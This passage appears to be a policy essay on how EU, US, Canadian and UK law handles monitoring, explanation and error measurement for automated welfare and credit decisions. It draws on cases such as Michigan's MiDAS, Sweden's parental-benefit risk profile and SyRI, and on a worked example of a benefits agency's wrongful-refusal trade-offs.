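None of these items is a measured error rate. The deployer sends the results to the authority and must update the assessment if something in it changes. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the supplier, and the Omnibus also lets it include parts of its data-protection assessment. These are sensible ways to save work, but an agency that copies a supplier's assessment may also copy assumptions about claimants who differ from its own.

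*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine deployers more rigorously. On that reading, a country could require the benefits agency to estimate its caseworkers' errors before launch. The paper contrasts this with suppliers' duties, which the Act harmonises fully.

### What suppliers must monitor and report

The AI Act gives suppliers the clearest duty to monitor results. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include an appropriate level of accuracy, so an authority could reasonably expect the data to cover wrong decisions.

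However, the supplier of the benefits network cannot re-decide claims because the agency has the files. Under Article 72, deployers only "may" supply data, and under Article 26 they must inform suppliers "where relevant". Each organisation could therefore expect the other to count the errors. The agency can avoid this by specifying in the contract who pays for random audits and who receives the results.

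The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. It was originally due to set a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced this with a voluntary one so that suppliers could adapt their plans to their own organisations. If the guidance recommends an audit of adverse decisions, it could still influence contracts across the EU.

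Suppliers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days after they, or in some cases the deployer, learn of an incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

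These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a steady rate of error. The agency's 3,600 wrongful refusals a year look like ordinary letters, and the deadlines start to run only when someone notices a serious incident. Whether a group of such refusals counts as a serious incident is partly a legal question. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025) reports that the Commission did not open a consultation on a draft until 26 September 2025.

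### Whether six months of logs is enough

Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for many of the checks the benefits agency needs. If the agency deleted logs after six months and drew its audit sample at the end of each year, it would have logs for only about 15,000 of the year's 30,000 refusals. It could still re-decide the older claims from the paper files, but it could not tell which score or model version had produced each refusal. If the bank also kept logs for only six months, it would have deleted them long before a loan defaulted in its third year.

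The word "appropriate" supports a longer period, but a deployer that wants to save money can cite the stated minimum. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which may exclude logs on the supplier's computers.

Data-protection law, however, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Before launch, the agency should therefore list monitoring later outcomes as a purpose and explain why it needs to keep the data for six years. If it does this only after launch, it may have had no good legal basis for keeping the files.

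### Group data for finding bias

An agency that compares errors between ethnic groups needs data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus now allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. They may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

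The deployer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, which makes long-term monitoring harder. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, a correction that had worked on old applications was followed by a bias in the opposite direction. An agency that had deleted its sensitive data after such a correction would need to ask new claimants for theirs to find out whether the correction had lasted.

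The rules also forbid other parties from accessing this data, so an outside auditor would probably have to write the analysis and let the agency run it, despite the weaknesses of that arrangement. A list of claimants by ethnicity is a privacy risk and could do great harm if misused. But the law makes it easier to ignore a gap between groups than to track it for years.

### What counts as a decision

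Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Having a person sign each decision, or selling only a score, does not necessarily exempt an organisation from this rule.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (SCHUFA, C-634/21).

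The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly because, under a narrow interpretation, the credit agency would not have to give an explanation, as it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one, as it did not know how the score was produced.

The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. It does not settle whether the same reasoning applies when a caseworker uses a score from their own agency's network, but the argument extends fairly easily to that case. If caseworkers sign 97 per cent of proposed refusals, a claimant's lawyer could argue that the score in effect determines the decision. The agency's blind second decisions would then be useful evidence in court, because they show how much seeing the network's answer changes caseworkers' decisions.

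### What explanation is owed

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know what her GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant in her case.

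The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose which change to mention.

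If an organisation objects to the request on grounds of trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. A country cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always outweigh the request. This is an important gain for claimants, although the authority may see much more of the information than they do.

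The AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

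According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That may be true for fully automated credit decisions. Article 86 could matter more for the benefits agency, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The woman with the back injury could use it even if the agency proved that a caseworker had carefully considered her claim.

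It is unclear whether she could use the Article 86 right yet. Sozialministerium (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the manual predates the Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed parts of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading its date has not changed. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are among the postponed parts. The starting dates of Articles 72 and 73 are unclear for the same reason.

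Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies already requires officials to give reasons for important decisions. They list as an open question what a right to explanation can deliver when the only available explanations are approximations made after the decision.

### American rules on testing and bias audits

M-25-21 comes closer to requiring federal agencies to measure results. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for adverse effects, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If the supplier will not reveal the model, the agency must test it another way, such as by submitting cases and studying the outputs.

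Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using systems that do not follow them. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

An agency could comply fully without counting wrongful refusals, because the memorandum does not specify how many cases to check or what counts as an error. One agency could re-decide a random sample while another tracked processing times and complaints. A later administration can also replace the memorandum without going to Congress, as this administration replaced its predecessor's.

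Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates between groups, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool even if the audit finds a very large gap between groups, although rejected applicants might use the finding in a discrimination case.

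Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

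The fact that there were only two complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law. Applicants may not know that software assessed them, and those who do may not be able to reach anyone to complain. The law also covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and outsiders can rarely tell how much weight an employer gives a score. A missing audit may be a violation, or the employer may have concluded that the law does not apply.

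Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, went much further. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, assess the systems' impact every year, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal. In 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Pressure to replace it continued, so an organisation should check the current statute before relying on this description.

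### Canada's directive and the UK's records

Canada's directive first requires departments to complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry more requirements, such as obtaining an outside review or leaving the final decision to a person. Departments must publish the assessment before launch and monitor outcomes on a schedule afterwards.

Departments must also publish information on whether a system is effective and efficient in meeting its programme's objectives. This could become a real duty to report results, depending on how a department defines those objectives. If the objective is to shorten the queue, the benefits agency could report success while wrongly refusing more people. The agency would need an audit to tell whether it was meeting an objective to pay everyone who is entitled.

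The UK's standard requires departments to document what a tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and how well it performs, and to publish the record. This helps journalists and researchers find out that a tool exists, which is often the first obstacle. But the standard is government policy and carries no fine, and the performance section may contain only the supplier's accuracy figure.

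### A compliant agency with an unknown error rate

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and launches a new network in 2028. The agency files an assessment that names group B as likely to be affected, assigns trained caseworkers to oversee the network and keeps its logs for six months. In its letter to the woman with the back injury, the agency explains that the network scored her record, that her medical report and work history affected the score most, and that two more years of recent work would have brought her below the threshold.

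The supplier also has a monitoring plan, under which it tracks outages and changes in the scores and tests once a year how well the network reproduces experienced caseworkers' decisions. The network scores 95 per cent on this test. Every document is accurate and every claimant who asks gets a clear answer, but the number of wrongful refusals could be 1,000 or 6,000 a year.

A strict authority might reject the supplier's plan because agreement with caseworkers is not the same as accuracy about entitlement. That would be a good reading of Article 72, but the authority would have to notice the difference. A more lenient authority could accept the plan without ignoring any explicit requirement. Most of this gap would close if a national rule required public bodies to re-decide a random sample of adverse decisions each year and publish how many they had got wrong.

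### What oversight bodies can compel

Powers vary between countries, but the main public bodies usually have these:

| Body | What it can compel | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Records and explanations from public bodies | Reverse a decision, or fine anyone |
| Ombudsman | Documents and answers about how an agency treats people | Make the agency accept a recommendation |
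| Data-protection authority | Information, access to data and premises, and an end to unlawful processing | Decide whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit |
| Court | Evidence, a new decision and sometimes an end to the whole system | Help people who never bring a case |

An audit office is probably best placed to measure errors, because it can see the files of people who never complained. It could hire assessors to decide a sample of cases again, although many audits examine only whether an agency followed its procedures. Ombudsmen hear more directly from people who were harmed, but a department can decline their recommendations, as one in Australia did over its aged-care tool.

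Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also ask the authority that supervises AI systems for any documentation the Act requires. That authority must obtain it from the supplier or deployer if necessary. This may uncover an error rate that the agency did not disclose, but only if someone measured it.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over a smaller set of systems. It alone supervises suppliers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, such as border and police authorities' own systems. If the agency bought a benefits tool from such a supplier, the AI Office would supervise the supplier and a national authority would supervise the agency, so an investigation into wrongful refusals could need both.

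The AI Office can order a supplier to give it access to a system and to preserve data. It can also enter premises, copy records, appoint outside experts, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. An order to preserve data is especially useful where the law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it cannot recover anything the company has already deleted.

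A court can halt a system altogether, as one in The Hague did in 2020 with SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to find possible welfare fraud. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked, and they ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. They ruled without an estimate of how many people the system had wrongly flagged.

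## Deciding whether to keep, correct or withdraw a system

Unlike the judges in the SyRI case, the benefits agency has an estimate of how often its system is wrong, but it can't decide whether to keep the system from that estimate alone. The network makes about 7,100 errors a year, compared with the caseworkers' 8,000. It wrongly grants benefits to 1,500 fewer people (3,500 against 5,000) but wrongly refuses 600 more (3,600 against 3,000).

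If one wrongful refusal is as bad as *w* wrongful grants, the network does more harm than the caseworkers did when

600*w* > 1,500, or *w* > 2.5

The monitoring plan set *w* at 2, which favours the network. A minister could instead set it at 3, which would favour the caseworkers, and no audit could show that either value was wrong.

The audit's margin of error makes the choice harder. At the low end of its interval, 2,820 wrongful refusals, the network makes fewer errors of both kinds than the caseworkers, so it is better whatever the value of *w*. At the high end, 4,380, the network is worse once *w* exceeds about 1.1. Even with *w* at 2, the network becomes worse above 3,750 wrongful refusals, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true number is higher than that.

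The totals also don't show which groups bear the errors. The agency's plan is weak here because its baseline does not divide the caseworkers' errors by group. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly refused 2,300 people in group A and 700 in group B. The network's estimated figures are 2,250 and 1,350, so it would have slightly reduced wrongful refusals in group A and nearly doubled them in group B. Someone who could accept 600 extra wrongful refusals spread across all claimants might well reject them if the increase fell entirely on group B, especially as the gain from fewer wrongful grants goes to taxpayers.

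### Changing the threshold or sending claims to people

The mildest response is to change the threshold. If a share *p* of the claimants with a certain score are entitled, refusing them all does less harm than granting them all only when *wp* is smaller than 1 − *p*, which means

*p* < 1 / (1 + *w*)

When *w* is 2, the agency should refuse claims at a given score only if fewer than a third of those claimants are entitled. When *w* is 3, the limit is a quarter.

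Suppose 4,000 of the 30,000 refusals have scores between 0.60 and 0.65, and an extra audit finds that 30 per cent of them are wrong. If the agency raised the threshold to 0.65, it would pay 1,200 more people who are entitled and 2,800 who are not. It could instead have caseworkers decide those 4,000 claims from the original documents, without seeing the network's answer. Suppose the caseworkers would wrongly refuse 300 of the 1,200 people who are entitled and wrongly grant the claims of 700 of the 2,800 who are not.

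| Option | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Weighted total, *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| Network as it is | 3,600 | 3,500 | 7,100 | 10,700 | 14,300 |
| Threshold of 0.65 | 2,400 | 6,300 | 8,700 | 11,100 | 13,500 |
| Caseworkers decide the 4,000 borderline claims | 2,700 | 4,200 | 6,900 | 9,600 | 12,300 |

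On these figures, the last option produces fewer errors of both kinds than the old process, so people who disagree about *w* could still all prefer it. It requires 4,000 careful decisions a year. The agency should first run a trial with blind second decisions, because caseworkers have already signed all of these refusals once and may do no better the second time.

Changing the threshold shifts harm between claimants and taxpayers, so the officials who set *w* should make that decision, not the supplier. An operations manager can safely be allowed to send more claims to caseworkers. If the errors fall mainly on group B, it would be safer to send caseworkers the types of claim in which those errors are concentrated than to give the group its own threshold. A separate threshold would mean deciding claims partly by group membership, which discrimination law may forbid.

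### Going back, suspending and withdrawing

Returning to an earlier version is a good remedy for a fault that began with an update. The agency can compare the two versions on saved claims, as it would before accepting an update. If the older version does better, the operations manager should be able to restore it the same day. Restoring it would not help if the fault came from a change in the law, because the older version would also apply the old rules.

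Suspension is appropriate when results breach the stop limit, or when there is a credible sign of serious harm whose size nobody yet knows. Under the monitoring plan, the head of audit can order a suspension without anyone else's approval. Restarting the system should be harder, requiring both evidence that the fault is gone and a second person's agreement.

A stop order also requires staff to decide the claims that the network proposes to refuse, about 120 every working day. If the agency has dismissed the caseworkers who could do this, disabled people will wait without money while it hires new ones, and managers will have a defensible reason to keep a bad system running. The monitoring plan reduces this problem by stopping only the refusals, so the network can go on proposing grants.

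Withdrawing a system makes sense when corrections keep failing (as they did in Amsterdam), when a simpler system works as well, or when nobody can establish whether its decisions are right. Withdrawal changes policy and costs public money, so ministers or the agency's board should decide, unless a court or regulator does so first. They could also give the network an end date from the start, so that its supporters would have to produce evidence for keeping it longer.

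### Putting past decisions right

None of these steps helps people the network has already refused. The audit found 72 of them and implies about 3,500 more. Because the agency saved the model version and threshold for each claim, it can list everyone a faulty version refused, including those who never appealed, and reopen their cases itself.

The agency could start with the 4,000 borderline refusals, where it would find about 1,200 entitled people. The other 26,000 files contain about 2,400 more, but fewer than one in ten of those files would lead to a payment. The agency may be tempted to stop after the first group, which would leave two-thirds of the wrongly refused people unpaid. If it cannot re-decide every file, it should at least offer a free review with no deadline to everyone whose file it leaves out.

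Back payments do not repair all the harm caused by wrongly refusing a benefit. A claimant may have borrowed at high interest, lost her home, or been refused other help that depends on the benefit. The agency's files won't contain most of this, so staff have to ask her. They should also correct her record wherever the agency has sent it, and remove the wrongful refusal from the data used to train the system's next version. Otherwise the mistake could count against her again.

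### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had to decide whether to keep, correct or withdraw its computer system, MiDAS, after it had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded. It was not a neural network, though people often cite it as a warning about AI. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

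When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and what a claimant had told the agency, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The system had no way of assessing intent, but it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency if she did not reply within 10 days, or 14 days on paper. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

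The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system issued a demand for the money, and the agency could then take the claimant's tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013 and no longer read the agency's messages. In 2015 the agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a penalty of $28,380.

The agency created some discrepancies itself by averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job. If the agency spread her wages evenly over the quarter, she would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. In an interim review of cases that staff had helped decide, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that it had averaged wages in 72 per cent of the findings it reversed.

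According to Government Technology, MiDAS made fraud findings without a human check from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including on cases that went back to 2007. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described who could have stopped it in a later opinion in the *Cahoo* case. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected the debts had no power to stop collecting. The agency's director had that power and used it after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Three months later, federal officials formally found a breach of their regulations.

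The warnings may have been easier to ignore because the state was collecting more money. Penalties and interest paid into a state fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

### Where the 93 per cent came from

MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, Michigan Building Trades (2017) reported. The famous figure is therefore a false discovery rate for part of the fraud findings, and nobody had drawn that part at random. It does not mean that MiDAS mishandled 93 per cent of unemployment claims. (A similar figure of 92 per cent has a different origin. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces it to appeals, only 8 per cent of which upheld the fraud finding.)

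The state later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 70 per cent of the 62,784 findings. If the 22,427 cases in the first review were all among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74 per cent of the rest, which would make the first batch worse than average. The lower reversal rate for investigators does not measure how much they improved decisions, because they may have received different kinds of case. According to the district court, staff could also apply the same logic trees as the computer, which would limit how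 many of its errors they could catch.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so a reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. These claimants would have had to repay the excess, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

### What the accused received

In 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. It had already agreed, in settling a lawsuit, to suspend collection and review the automated findings without requiring claimants to appeal first. But it did not always reach them. The agency had found Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refunds and taken $5,983.71 from them, so it could presumably have found her address too, but the new decision it mailed her in 2016 came back undelivered.

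Compensation for the harm took much longer. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway. It admitted its mistake in September 2015 and later returned the money. He and others sued over the lack of a fair hearing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution in this way.

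The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the resulting $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses", and that those who had suffered a traumatic event as a result would receive extra.

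The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so fewer than one in ten shared in the settlement. One reason is a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling that people had to bring their claims within six months of losing their property, a short deadline for someone who may not know why her tax refund is missing. In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit cleared two of the agency's supervisors of liability to the four remaining plaintiffs.

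### Sweden's profile of parents

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, but did not establish fraud. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, journalists found in 2024 that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. It also largely missed men and rich people who had cheated.

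The agency had received earlier warnings. Its official inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected that conclusion, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). Two years later the agency's data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

The agency had stopped using the model by about the start of August 2025, although news reports generally date the suspension to November. Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, had opened an inquiry in June, and the agency replied on 5 September that the profile had been out of use for just over a month. IMY closed the case on 18 November because there was no longer anything to examine (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). IMY calls the system a machine-learning risk profile but does not specify the type of model, so it may or may not have been a neural network.

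IMY did not rule on whether the profile had been lawful, and it did not order a review of past investigations. If regulators always close a case once an agency switches a system off, they will stop harmful systems sooner, but this will not help the people those systems singled out.

The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the profile back, because employers now supply data on absences, which the agency expected to be fairly accurate. This seems a good reason to withdraw a profile, because an employer's record is direct evidence of whether a parent was off work on a given day, and the parent can dispute the record if it is wrong.

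### Whether good results can replace reasons

Neither case shows what an agency should do with an opaque model that is rarely wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends the use of such models in medicine. He points out that doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands, such as lithium, and that they used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medicine also has a long record of plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful testing protects patients better than demanding explanations does, particularly if that demand would lead doctors to choose a less accurate system.

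In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests when dealing with powerful institutions they can't easily avoid, such as employers, courts and welfare offices. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan. After a decision, they need to know how the institution applied those rules so that they can correct mistakes and hold someone responsible.

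Suppose the benefits agency improves its network until it wrongly refuses only 500 people a year, compared with 3,000 for the caseworkers. The woman with the back injury is one of the 500. She is entitled to the benefit, but her refusal letter contains only a score.

London's argument is strong here. The applicant's risk of being wrongly refused was a sixth of what it would have been with caseworkers. If the agency brought caseworkers back so that it could give everyone reasons, about 2,500 more people a year would lose money they were owed, and they could reasonably question what use the reasons were to them. The reasons caseworkers give may also not be their real ones.

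But the medical comparison no longer holds after the decision. If lithium does not help a patient, she and her doctor can notice and try something else, whereas a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one in the agency's records. A patient can also decline a treatment, but the claimant has nowhere else to apply. The claimant also has a legal right to the benefit if she meets its conditions, and the network being right about most other people does not rebut evidence that she meets them.

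By Vredenburgh's argument, the letter lacks the information the claimant needs to contest the decision. If it said that she could walk 200 metres, and cited the report that supposedly showed this, she could send evidence that she can't. Someone would have to identify the legal condition she was judged to fail and the evidence for that judgment, but the agency would not need to understand the network's calculations. To plan ahead, she may also need some general information about the network, for example that it tends to score claims with short medical reports badly.

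Explaining every refusal clearly would still leave most errors uncorrected, because only a third of wrongly refused claimants in the earlier figures appealed successfully. A system with readable rules can also fail to give reasons, as MiDAS did when its notices did not explain why the agency believed that a misstatement was intentional.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because London's is about which process to choose and Vredenburgh's is about what the agency owes each person afterwards. The agency could let the network grant claims if its results are good enough, but refuse a claim only when someone who has read the documents can state which condition the claimant fails and why. That would take staff time, and caseworkers might write reasons to fit the network's proposal, so the agency would have to keep testing them by having them decide some cases without seeing the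 proposal. The extra work seems justified when the decision is to refuse money that a disabled person lives on.

### A ban or regulated use

Some critics think that certain systems should not exist, even if their results are good and the reasons for their decisions are clear. In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover handwritten rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even when a person makes the final decision.

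Amnesty argues that nobody can reliably measure the risk of fraud, so builders use substitutes such as honest mistakes in claims. MiDAS is a good example of the danger of doing this. Amnesty also objects that a profile treats someone as a suspect because she resembles other people. Investigators then find more violations in the groups they check most, and those findings may train the next profile. On this view, a higher detection rate cannot justify the unequal treatment.

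The definition probably doesn't cover the benefits network, because the network scores entitlement rather than rule-breaking. It would cover a fraud score for the same claimants.

The case for regulated use starts with the money that states pay out wrongly. *Utredning om digitalisering mot felaktiga utbetalningar i socialförsäkringen* (2025), from Sweden's social affairs ministry (Socialdepartementet), puts this at 15 to 20 billion kronor a year across the state welfare systems and argues that it erodes trust in social insurance. The total includes mistakes as well as fraud, and is not an estimate of what a profile would save. TCO, a Swedish confederation of trade unions, accepts that the agency should use relevant indicators to choose cases for review, but wants follow-up to make sure that this does not unjustifiably target certain groups.

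Suppose 3 per cent of payments are wrong. An agency that checks 5,000 people at random will find about 150 wrong payments and investigate about 4,850 people whose payments are correct. If 15 per cent of the people a profile selects have wrong payments, the agency can find the same 150 with 1,000 checks and investigate only 850 people needlessly. A defender of profiling would point out that 4,000 fewer people are investigated needlessly, while Amnesty would ask who the 850 are and whether they come from the same groups every year.

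How much this matters depends on what a check involves. Comparing a claim with an employer's record while payments continue is a small burden. A check that stops someone's income, or treats an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, can ruin them. Amnesty's evidence of serious, repeated harm strongly supports banning profiles that trigger such measures. Past failures are weaker support for its broader claim that no profile could be accurate enough to be useful, because many of them involved poor labels or no proper testing.

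If a government wants to keep a profile for milder checks, it should also check a random sample of people and publish both sets of results by group. This would show whether the profile finds more wrong payments than random selection does, and whom it overlooks. The Swedish agency refused to give journalists information about its profile, citing confidentiality.
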